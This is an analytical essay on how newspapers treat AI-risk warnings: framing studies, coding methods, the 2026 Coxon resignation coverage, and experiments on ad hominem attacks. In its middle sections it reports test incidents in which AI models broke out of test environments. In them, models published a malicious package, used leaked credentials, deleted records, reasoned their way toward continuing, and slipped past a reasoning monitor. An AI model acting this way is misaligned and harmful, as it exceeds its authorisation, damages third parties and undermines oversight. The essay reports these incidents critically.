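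If one mention is enough to count an article as containing a danger frame, the count also rises when articles get longer or discuss AI more. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, which alone would give danger frames more chances to appear. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, so the increase was not only an effect of length.

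These results are consistent with a press that follows the industry's agenda but often adds criticism. Many product stories that quote only the makers can fairly be called credulous. "Hostile to AI" describes some outlets, especially in North America, but not coverage as a whole. The samples all end by October 2024, so they don't show how newsrooms handled the warnings of 2026.

### Criticism of AI and criticism of people who warn about it

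Press hostility to AI risk claims could grow while coverage of AI became more favourable, because a newspaper that is hostile to AI may be friendly to people who warn about it. A front-page story that reports that AI could kill everyone and quotes three worried scientists with respect will score as very negative on a measure of tone. A story that calls the same scientists cranks and assures readers that AI is a useful tool may score as neutral or positive.

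Three of the articles that Horváthová (2025) analysed in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, show that attitudes to AI and attitudes to warnings about its risks can vary separately. A *Daily Mail* feature was hostile to AI but accepted the warnings. It called AI "sinister", cited Musk and Wozniak as luminaries of the technology world and suggested abandoning AI's development. The *Independent* reported the extinction statement largely through the words of its supporters. A *Guardian* column was hostile to both the warnings and the industry, and called talk of extinction silly, a distraction and a form of advertising for technology companies.

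Horváthová came closer than anyone else to studying how the press treats warnings. She searched for British newspaper articles about AI as an existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's launch and found 196 relevant ones in 33 newspapers. Most mentioned the subject only in passing. Their attitudes ranged from reinforcing the idea to criticising it. Her close reading of five articles shows how the different kinds of article work, but she did not count how many of the 196 took each position. She coded the material alone, and she stated that she opposed the focus on distant apocalyptic futures.

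None of the larger studies has a code for attacks on the people who give warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues' Warning frame identifies a speaker, but it would label "experts warn" and "so-called experts warn" the same way. Vicsek and colleagues recorded who appeared as a source. Seven of the eight articles that cited activists emphasised AI's drawbacks. This suggests that reporters used activists to criticise AI, but it doesn't show how reporters treated the activists. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes large-scale research on AI discourse as still a small field. It cites a scheme that divides AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that AI development should go faster), immediate societal risks and a balance of risks. This scheme also classifies stories by what they convey about the technology.

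Therefore, none of these results is evidence for or against press hostility to safety organisations. Increasingly negative coverage of AI may even mean that reporters have begun to believe the warnings about its risks.

### A study that would measure press hostility

Researchers who wanted to measure press hostility directly would first need to collect articles that mention an AI risk claim, rather than all articles about AI. They would then identify the passages that respond to the claim and code separately whether each one disputes the evidence, attacks the motive behind the claim, or uses ridicule. A passage could receive more than one code. The *Guardian* column would probably receive all three across its passages, since its author also thought the fear lacked a scientific basis. Only motive attacks and ridicule would count as press hostility.

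Coders would also have to record whose claim was being criticised, because attacks on Altman's motives should not be counted as attacks on safety organisations. They would record whether the criticism was in the reporter's own words or a quotation, and whether it appeared in a news report or an opinion column.

Ridicule is partly a matter of taste, so at least two people would have to code the same passages independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's α, which Vicsek and colleagues and the 27-country team both used:

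α = 1 − Do/De

Here Do is the disagreement the researchers observe and De is the disagreement they would expect if chance alone had matched the codes to the passages. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the coders disagree on 8 per cent of passages and would disagree on 40 per cent by chance, then

α = 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.80,

which is the level researchers commonly require. For a yes-or-no code, chance disagreement is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" codes. It is about 0.40 if the coders find ridicule in 28 per cent of passages.

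Percentage agreement can mislead when a code is rare. Suppose coders find ridicule in only 5 per cent of passages and again disagree on 8 per cent. They still agree 92 per cent of the time, but the disagreement expected by chance is now only 9.5 per cent, so α falls to about 0.16. Two coders who never recorded any ridicule would agree on every passage, however much ridicule there was. For the same reason, Ryazanov and colleagues' agreement of "above 75%" on three categories is hard to interpret. If the three had been equally common, agreement of exactly 75 per cent would give an α of about 0.63. Researchers should report α separately for each code, because good agreement about evidence could hide poor agreement about ridicule.

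The sample would not have to be enormous. If motive attacks appear in about 10 per cent of articles, estimating that share to within 3 percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384 articles.

Comparing types of claimant would need roughly that many for each type, which may be hard to find for small safety organisations that newspapers seldom mention. A language model could help code a larger collection once people had coded a reference sample, but GPT-4o's uneven scores suggest testing it on each code first. It would probably make the most mistakes on irony.

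Researchers would also need to compare the warnings with other claims, because reporters rightly question company executives' motives on many subjects. The same coders could examine articles about optimistic claims, such as a promise that AI will soon cure most diseases. If reporters attacked the motives behind warnings and promises equally often, the cause would more likely be general distrust of AI companies than hostility to AI risk claims. Altman and Amodei have made both kinds of claim, so researchers could also compare how reporters treat warnings and promises from the same person.

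## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the coverage of September 2026

The published counts of AI news stop in October 2024, almost two years before the AI risk claim that drew the most attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Reporters and columnists with very different views of AI then wrote about the same few facts, so readers can compare what they stressed and left out.

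### Coxon's posts and his colleagues' replies

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the next lines, which Axios quoted, he denied that this was a marketing stunt and wrote that executives toned down their language for the press but expressed fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), describes his later posts. In one, Coxon explained that people at Anthropic carried on because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. In another, he suggested that the answer might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

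Coxon's first post had 86 million views by the next morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

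Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it do what its makers intend). The Next Web built its story around this admission. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The blogger paddo thinks these replies explain the enormous reach, because they turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure. Coxon attributed it to timing, since AI models had broken out of test environments that summer. Both explanations are plausible, and the number of views isn't evidence for one over the other.

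Amodei joined the debate on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reported that he saw the speed of progress as a warning sign, and the next day the network headlined its longer interview with his remark that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He also told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But they disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

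### How news reports framed the resignation

The Associated Press report by Huamani (2026) attributed almost everything to Coxon, including how long he had worked in the industry. The full version, MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), linked his posts to the summer's break-ins and noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In Entman's terms, it presented loss of control as the problem and competition as the cause, but suggested no remedy.

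Axios made the story about three insiders rather than one man who had left, which gave the warning more authority from the first line. CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, called the revelations alarming but "also not new", and recalled that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety. That context helps readers see the resignation as part of a long argument within the industry. CNN also wrote that Coxon had "spilled the beans", although company leaders had been warning of extinction in public since 2023.

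Some summaries changed Coxon's argument. PBS News Hour titled its interview with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), which suggests that the companies were not paying attention. Coxon's complaint was that they understood the risks and went ahead anyway. The Next Web was more careful, noting that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake.

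Political leaning made little difference at first. Harding's report for the Daily Wire, a conservative site, quoted Coxon's line that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), published by the left-wing Novara Media, quoted the same line. Coxon was accusing two rich companies of recklessness, so a newsroom could distrust the AI industry and still take his warning seriously, and even report it with some enthusiasm.

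Bode complained that a New York Times podcast went further, telling listeners that Coxon was engaged in a whistleblower's "rebellion" that would "change everything". Bode quoted only those words, too few to judge whether anyone on the programme questioned Coxon. If the summary is fair, the podcast made a prediction about politics as well as reporting a resignation.

### Evidence, motive and ridicule

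Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made the most careful criticism. Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or examples of executives disregarding a warning, and had named no project that someone could shut down. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not really a whistleblower because he had revealed nothing private about either company. Forlini still thought the public needed to hear from insiders, and suggested that a post without details might make it easier for others to speak. Her complaint that he proposed nothing specific overlooked the temporary ban, though he mentioned it in only one phrase and hardly laid out a plan.

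Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* is an example of ridicule in an otherwise informative article. It recommended hearing Coxon's best-known sentence from someone at a campfire with a torch under their chin, and ended by remarking that Coxon would have more career choices than he had the week before. But it also explained that he could not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value, and mentioned that he had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted (paddo timed the gap at 18 minutes). Some sceptics took the exclusive as a sign of a coordinated campaign, but it looks more like an ordinary embargo, which companies use all the time.

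Bode combined all three kinds of criticism. He wrote that Coxon and others had "zero evidence", that Coxon had spoken up only after making "a small fortune", and that four months at Anthropic was barely long enough to learn the lunch menu. He mainly criticised the press, which he thought preferred a story about killer software to one about corporate power. Linehan also criticised the coverage, but for leaving readers "uncomfortably short on answers", a complaint that involved no hostility to Coxon.

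In October a British campaign group, Pull the Plug, published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a similar attack by the freelance writer Jones (2026). He called the warnings criti-hype and complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers" and seldom ask for evidence. But he also described the existential threat as "very real", giving as examples rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure. A count of hostile articles would have to include this one, although Jones accepts much of what he ridicules others for saying.

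| Writer | Evidence | Motive | Ridicule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forlini | No documents or examples | None, and she credits him for giving up shares | Little |
| Gizmodo | None, though it points out that his news was old | A hint about his career prospects | "Doomlord", the campfire joke |
| Bode | "Zero evidence" | He had already made money, and doom talk helps the industry | The lunch menu joke |
| Jones | No mechanism and no proof | Warnings are self-promotion | "Boys crying wolf" |

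Only the last two columns count as press hostility. Forlini, Bode and Jones all objected to the lack of evidence, so their articles would still have been critical without the jokes and the remarks about money. Gizmodo complained only that Coxon's news was not new.

### Coxon's job and his shares

Several of these criticisms depend on facts Coxon supplied about himself. In an interview on 9 September for *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months, that employees' shares vest (become theirs to keep) after six, and that he had left before any of his did. He still held equity in OpenAI.

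| Account | Time at Anthropic | Anthropic equity | OpenAI equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | "Three years" at the two companies together | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mills | Four months | Left two months before it vested | Still held |
| Gizmodo | "A matter of months" | Left before it vested | Not mentioned |
| Forlini | "Three years" at the two companies together | Given up | Not mentioned |
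| paddo | Four months, but from July | Left before it vested | Not mentioned |
| Bode | Four months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Associated Press can hardly be blamed, because it published hours before the Axios interview and had asked Coxon for comment without success, but the others wrote later. Coxon's own phrase, "three years doing pre-training research at both", is accurate as a total, but about eight ninths of that time was at OpenAI, so a reader could think he knew Anthropic much better than he did. The July starting date, which paddo took from the Daily Caller, doesn't fit the rest of the story, because someone who joined in July would have been at Anthropic for ten weeks at most and would have been at least three months short of vesting.

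Critics who focused on Coxon's four months at Anthropic left out his years at OpenAI, the other company he accused, and the Anthropic shares he gave up. He could have stayed two more months and resigned with the shares, as Mills presumes earlier leavers did. Admirers didn't mention his OpenAI equity. Forlini, for instance, correctly wrote that giving up his Anthropic shares protected him from the charge of profiting from that company's stock market launch, but OpenAI was preparing a launch too.

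The OpenAI shares could have biased him in either direction. If talk of enormous power raises the value of AI companies, he stood to gain from it, but a ban on improving models would probably have cost him money. Bode may have meant these shares by "small fortune", but he gave no amount or source.

A more important omission than the money is that Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because, as he more or less put it, a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This is much milder than writing that neither company is acting responsibly. The headline on Mills's article nevertheless called him a whistleblower, a word to which Krietzberg rightly objected. The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), broadcast on 10 September and billed as his first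 long interview, also used the word.

### Whether there was any evidence

The evidence for Coxon's claims varied in strength. His claim about what people at AI companies believe had strong support within hours, because Hubinger and Benton confirmed it under their own names while still working at those companies. Bode did not mention their support, and Jones treated Hubinger's as more hype. Coxon's claim that the companies were behaving irresponsibly had weaker support, since he gave no examples. His claim that AI could kill everyone by about 2030 was a forecast from recent progress, which agreement among colleagues could not verify.

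Bode wrote that there was "zero evidence" that software was about to become "hyper-sentient" and kill everybody. The posts that news outlets quoted made a different prediction, that systems could hack anything and acquire "real power and resources", which a machine might do without being conscious. Jones wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. This was too strong, since Anthropic had published a report on that subject in June, though readers may reasonably want more than a company's account of itself.

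The best evidence available to reporters that week came from the summer's security failures. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. Some people treated even these admissions as advertising. In the rest of the headline to *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether this was a real worry or marketing, and one of its analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of having three incidents to OpenAI's one.

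### What happened in Anthropic's tests

On 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, Anthropic published a much longer analysis and added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer. The testers told Claude it had no internet access, but they had configured the environment wrongly, so it did have access. As is usual in such tests, Claude ran without the safeguards that stop customers from using it for hacking.

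The incident that most worried Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a provider of free, disposable email addresses, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, and the model used these to get into a real security company's database.

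The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

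In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue, and admitted that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

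In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. These findings would not serve Anthropic well as advertising, but the company still chose what to publish, so outside checks matter. It had agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate for at least eight weeks. One case was also discovered outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

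### From a break-in to extinction

These incidents support some steps in the argument for extinction risk much better than others. Mythos 5 looked for money and a phone number to win an exercise, a small but real instance of the resource-gathering that instrumental convergence predicts. The incidents also make it harder to believe that developers would notice trouble in time. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, after its first search of 141,000 records had missed it. A second search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

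The incidents give little support to the later steps. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated, tried to hide what they did or pursued any goal beyond finishing the exercise, and some of them tried to stop. OpenAI's models did communicate through unauthorised channels, but they too were taking a test. None of this resembles a system that resists being switched off, let alone one that defeats everyone who tries to do so. The direct remedy was also mundane. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

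How much someone should change their mind depends on how surprising the incidents would be if AI were not heading for catastrophe. Suppose a reader starts with a 5 per cent probability of extinction, and thinks such incidents twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds double from 5:95 to 10:95, and the probability rises to

10/(10 + 95) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

A sceptic who thinks careless testing would produce break-ins either way should stay at about 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why two reasonable people could read Anthropic's report and still disagree about Coxon. It is wrong to say there is "no evidence" for the case as a whole, though it would have been fair to say there is "no direct evidence that AI can or will kill everyone".

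### Trump, climate change and Fox News

The first political reactions crossed party lines. Lichtenberg noted that within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Megyn Kelly, a conservative host, gave Coxon a long and apparently sympathetic hearing. But doubts had begun to appear on the right. On the same day, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become a lot more complicated.

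*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the approaching elections. In six posts on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, blamed Democrats for stoking it and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He called it "even wilder" than the investigation of his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam", according to *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report in RTL Today. The conservative site Legal Insurrection ran an article by Eastman (2026) under the headline *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*.

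Trump also asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Bode believed they wanted it because it would protect them from competition. Both men attacked the motives behind the warnings, but they can't both be right about what regulation would do to the companies. Someone who already distrusts Amodei could accept either story without learning anything about AI.

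On 21 September Trump returned to the subject in a post that linked the warnings with "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'", as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). Coxon apparently had this post in mind when he said on Fox News that Trump could be "a great person to make a deal" with China, and that he agreed with the president that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode, who quoted the remarks, called this climate change denialism and a reason to doubt that Coxon was a reliable narrator.

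Coxon didn't deny in the quoted words that the climate is warming, but they were still a strange thing for him to say. Trump was using the supposed failure of climate warnings to dismiss warnings like Coxon's, and Coxon accepted that premise on television. He may have been trying to win over an audience that trusted Trump, and a deal with China would need the president's support. But a view about climate change has very little to do with what AI companies' staff believe, and the interview did not weaken Hubinger's confirmation. Bode also complained that no journalist had asked Coxon how he voted. The answer would have led readers to place him on a political side, which by then would probably have made the coverage worse.

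### How far the episode can be generalised

These articles are easy to find because they were striking, so they are not a random sample. "AI Doomlord" is more memorable than an agency report that dozens of local sites might reprint unchanged. Even a random sample would need to be fairly large. If a researcher picked ten news reports at random and found no attack on motives in any of them, the true share of reports containing one could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

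Coxon's case was also unusual because newsrooms could not easily ignore a post with 100 million views. Sharma's resignation in February had reached about a million. The case is therefore weak evidence of how reporters treat a warning that nobody has read yet. Lichtenberg adds that repetition alone can spread a belief, whether or not it is true, and the same goes for doubts about the person who voiced it.

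Coxon was a former employee of two companies, not a member of a safety organisation, and the people Bode, Jones and Trump attacked along with him were mostly executives. If trust in safety organisations fell that month, hostile articles would be only one possible cause. Trump's posts, Amodei's interviews and the break-ins all reached the public within weeks of each other, so a poll taken afterwards could not separate their effects.

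## How attacks on a messenger change what people believe

Psychologists can isolate the effect of attacks like those on Coxon by giving randomly chosen people the same claim with different attacks on it, or with none. They have done this with claims about foot powder, vaccines and genetically modified food. Nobody seems to have done it with the claim that AI could kill everyone, so applying the results to AI requires care.

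### How much a warning is worth

Someone who can't check a warning can still ask how likely this person was to give it if there were no danger. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

The prior odds are the reader's probability, before hearing the warning, that the danger is real, divided by the probability that it is not. The posterior odds are what that ratio should be afterwards. P(warning | danger) is the probability that this person would give the warning if the danger were real. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule.

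Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader also thinks that a certain expert would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 per cent. A columnist then points out that the expert makes money from such warnings, and the reader decides that the expert would have given this one with probability 0.6 even if there were no danger. The warning should then raise the reader's belief only from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent.

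| The reader's view of the person warning | P(warning if danger) | P(warning if no danger) | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular motive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Has a reason to warn regardless | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 47% |

The last row describes someone like Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares. Having to give something up to speak discourages everyone, but it should discourage people who see little danger the most, so the warnings that remain are stronger evidence of danger.

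A real attack on motives can fit the second row. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, on why the heads of AI companies talk about doomsday: "It's part fundraising, it's part justifying their existence". The article also included the reply that they may simply be honest. Honesty only partly answers the attack, because a sincere person who would be frightened of AI whatever the facts also has a high P(warning | no danger), and that person's warning is no better evidence of danger than one made to raise money.

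### When discounting becomes a fallacy

The most a motive can do in this model is to make the two probabilities equal. The warning then carries no information, and the reader goes back to 10 per cent. A reader who ends up below 10 per cent, because Altman profits from talk of extinction and so extinction must be unlikely, has made a mistake. (There is an exception for people who would warn less if the danger were real, but they must be rare.)

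A messenger's motive also matters only for claims that readers take on trust. An argument, such as the one that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running, is equally good or bad whoever makes it. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments on why people miss this. Participants read short dialogues in which the second speaker insulted the first, and rated how reasonable the reply was on a seven-point scale. In some dialogues, the insult looked like a fair question about the first speaker's authority, although that speaker had never appealed to any. Frans van Eemeren and his colleagues found that participants judged these disguised insults less harshly.

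A third mistake is to attribute one person's motive to another. Suppose the head of an AI company and an unconnected professor both give the warning, and each is four times as likely to do so if the danger is real. Together they should raise the reader's belief from 10 to 64 per cent. If the reader discounts the company head's warning as in the second row of the table, belief rises only to 37 per cent. If the reader mistakes the professor for an industry figure and discounts that warning too, it reaches only 16 per cent. A headline that calls a mixed group of signatories "industry leaders" could therefore damage a non-profit more than an article attacking the industry would. These figures assume that the professor reached the conclusion independently.

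The same reasoning applies to critics. A columnist who would accuse any technology executive of greed has told readers very little about this one.

### Attacks on scientists

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on the scientist's evidence. The researchers ran the experiment first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from an online panel. Each participant read 24 scientific claims. Twelve were included only to disguise the study's purpose, six appeared alone, and six came with a sentence of criticism. The researchers chose obscure or invented claims so that participants wouldn't already have opinions about them.

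In one of them, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, participants might then read that his study had no control group, that he had faked data, that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, that his university had very low standards, or that colleagues thought him sloppy. They rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table gives the loss of support as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by how much the changes varied. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

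| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Faked data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Poor university | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Reputation for sloppiness | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Barnes and colleagues found that a conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flawed study or fraud, though they had expected flaws in the evidence to matter more than anything about the person. Attacks on competence had no statistically significant effect.

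The Bayesian account suggests that this response can be rational. If a missing control group and a consultancy fee each make a claim nearly useless as evidence, each should return readers to what they believed before, and the two effects should be about equal. The ratings roughly fit. Barnes and colleagues report the average rating without an attack for only one claim, and it was 3.03. Adding the students' average shift for a conflict of interest, 0.59, gives 3.62, which is close to the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Readers seem to have ignored Dr Martinez rather than concluded that foot powder causes cancer. The result for competence is harder to defend as rational, because a sloppy scientist's findings are weaker evidence.

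The pattern suggests that remarks about money will hurt people who warn about AI more than jokes about inexperience will. Two features of the experiment probably make its effects larger than those of a newspaper column. The questionnaire presented each accusation as a fact, while readers of a column know that they are reading one writer's opinion. Martinez also had a plain interest in making his claim, because the company sold the powder. It is less clear whether an AI company benefits from saying that its product might kill everyone. A safety organisation's interest is clearer, because donors who fear catastrophe pay for its work.

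### Hostile comments on subjects people care about

Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, used topics on which people already disagreed. In their first study, 144 Germans, most of them students, saw Facebook posts from an invented science page about homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees and childhood vaccination. Each post reported a scientific finding, and a comment beneath it made one of four criticisms: the researchers were incompetent, they had a conflict of interest, their methods were unsuitable, or the topic was too complex for such claims. Every participant saw each topic and each kind of criticism once.

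Participants' existing attitudes strongly predicted whether they agreed with the finding. The kind of comment added almost nothing to the prediction (χ² = 1.94, *p* = 0.585, compared with χ² = 287.54 for attitudes), and a second study gave nearly the same result. Comments about motives lowered the researchers' perceived integrity more than other comments did, but did not affect their perceived expertise. The kind of comment changed how credible the finding seemed only when experts had written the comments.

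Every post in the first study had a hostile comment, so these results compare one kind of hostile comment with another and can't show whether hostile comments as a whole lowered belief. Still, the contrast with the foot powder suggests that an attack on the person making a claim matters a lot to people with no opinion about it, because they rely on that person, and much less to people who have already made up their minds. The model shows the same pattern. The motive attack in the earlier example lowers belief only from about 4 per cent to just over 1 per cent for a reader who starts at 1 per cent, but from 63 per cent to 36 per cent for one who starts at 30 per cent.

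An attack's effect on a safety organisation's perceived integrity may matter more to the organisation than its effect on belief in AI risk. A reader can still think AI is dangerous but decide that a particular group is dishonest, and will then give less weight to what that group says next.

Rudeness can also divide an audience. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* cites an experiment by Ashley Anderson and colleagues in which uncivil comments under a blog post about nanotechnology made opponents of the technology think it riskier and supporters think it safer. Because these changes went in opposite directions, an average over the whole audience could have hidden them.

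### False alarms

A warning that fails to come true might damage trust even if no journalist attacks it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment, whose analysis included 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. A computer aid advised salting whenever the chance of frost passed a threshold that differed between groups. There were 18 frosts over 60 nights.

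| Threshold for advising salt | Warnings that were false alarms | Frosts without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that people acted no differently from a group without advice. Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer. The aid that people trusted most failed to warn of 11 out of 18 frosts, and they followed its advice least. So a forecaster who cares only about being trusted may warn too rarely. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling people the probability of frost raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and improved their decisions.

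Participants in this experiment learned the next morning whether the warning had been right. A correct warning of extinction can't earn the forecaster trust in this way because nobody would survive to give credit, but people will eventually notice if the warning is wrong. The record of extinction warnings can therefore only look neutral or bad, which is a reason for people who give them to make smaller predictions too, such as which safety tests the next models will fail.

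Stating a probability also helps here. Hubinger's figure is 10 per cent within a decade, while a sceptic might say 1 per cent. If everybody is still alive in ten years, that outcome will have been 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91 times, as likely on Hubinger's view as on the sceptic's, which is hardly any evidence against him. It would be much stronger evidence against someone who had said 90 per cent. But newspapers often leave out the number, and readers may remember only that someone from Anthropic said everyone would die.

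### Seeing hostility in neutral coverage

People who feel strongly about a subject tend to think the news is biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1985 by showing 144 Stanford students the same television reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim combined 34 studies of the effect in 2011 and found a moderate average correlation of about 0.3.

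The hostile media effect makes complaints from either side weak evidence of what newspapers print, because a safety researcher and an OpenAI lawyer could read the same balanced article and both feel unfairly treated. It is also a reason for any study that counts hostile stories to recruit coders with different views of AI.

A hostile article may do little harm among an organisation's supporters, who can attribute it to the reporter's prejudice. Some may even become more loyal, as readers of Slate Star Codex seem to have done when they rallied behind Scott Alexander. The people most likely to change their minds are those with no strong feelings about AI or the newspaper, and they are also the least likely to write in and complain.

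### Whether frightening people backfires

Some critics of extinction warnings think fear makes audiences stop listening. The largest test of this idea is "Appealing to Fear", a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues that combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of *d* = 0.29 compared with milder messages or none. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. The researchers found no conditions in which fear made people do the opposite of what the message recommended.

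Most of those messages concerned health and recommended an action individuals could take, such as getting a test or giving up cigarettes. People cannot avoid extinction by changing their own habits, so an AI risk claim can at best ask them to support a law or write to a politician, and many doubt that this works. Forlini's complaint that Coxon had not told the public what to do therefore has some experimental support, whatever one thinks of the evidence for his claim. The meta-analysis also measured whether people accepted the advice, not whether they trusted the person giving it, and a group could frighten people into signing a petition while still seeming manipulative to them.

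### Unfamiliar organisations and repeated attacks

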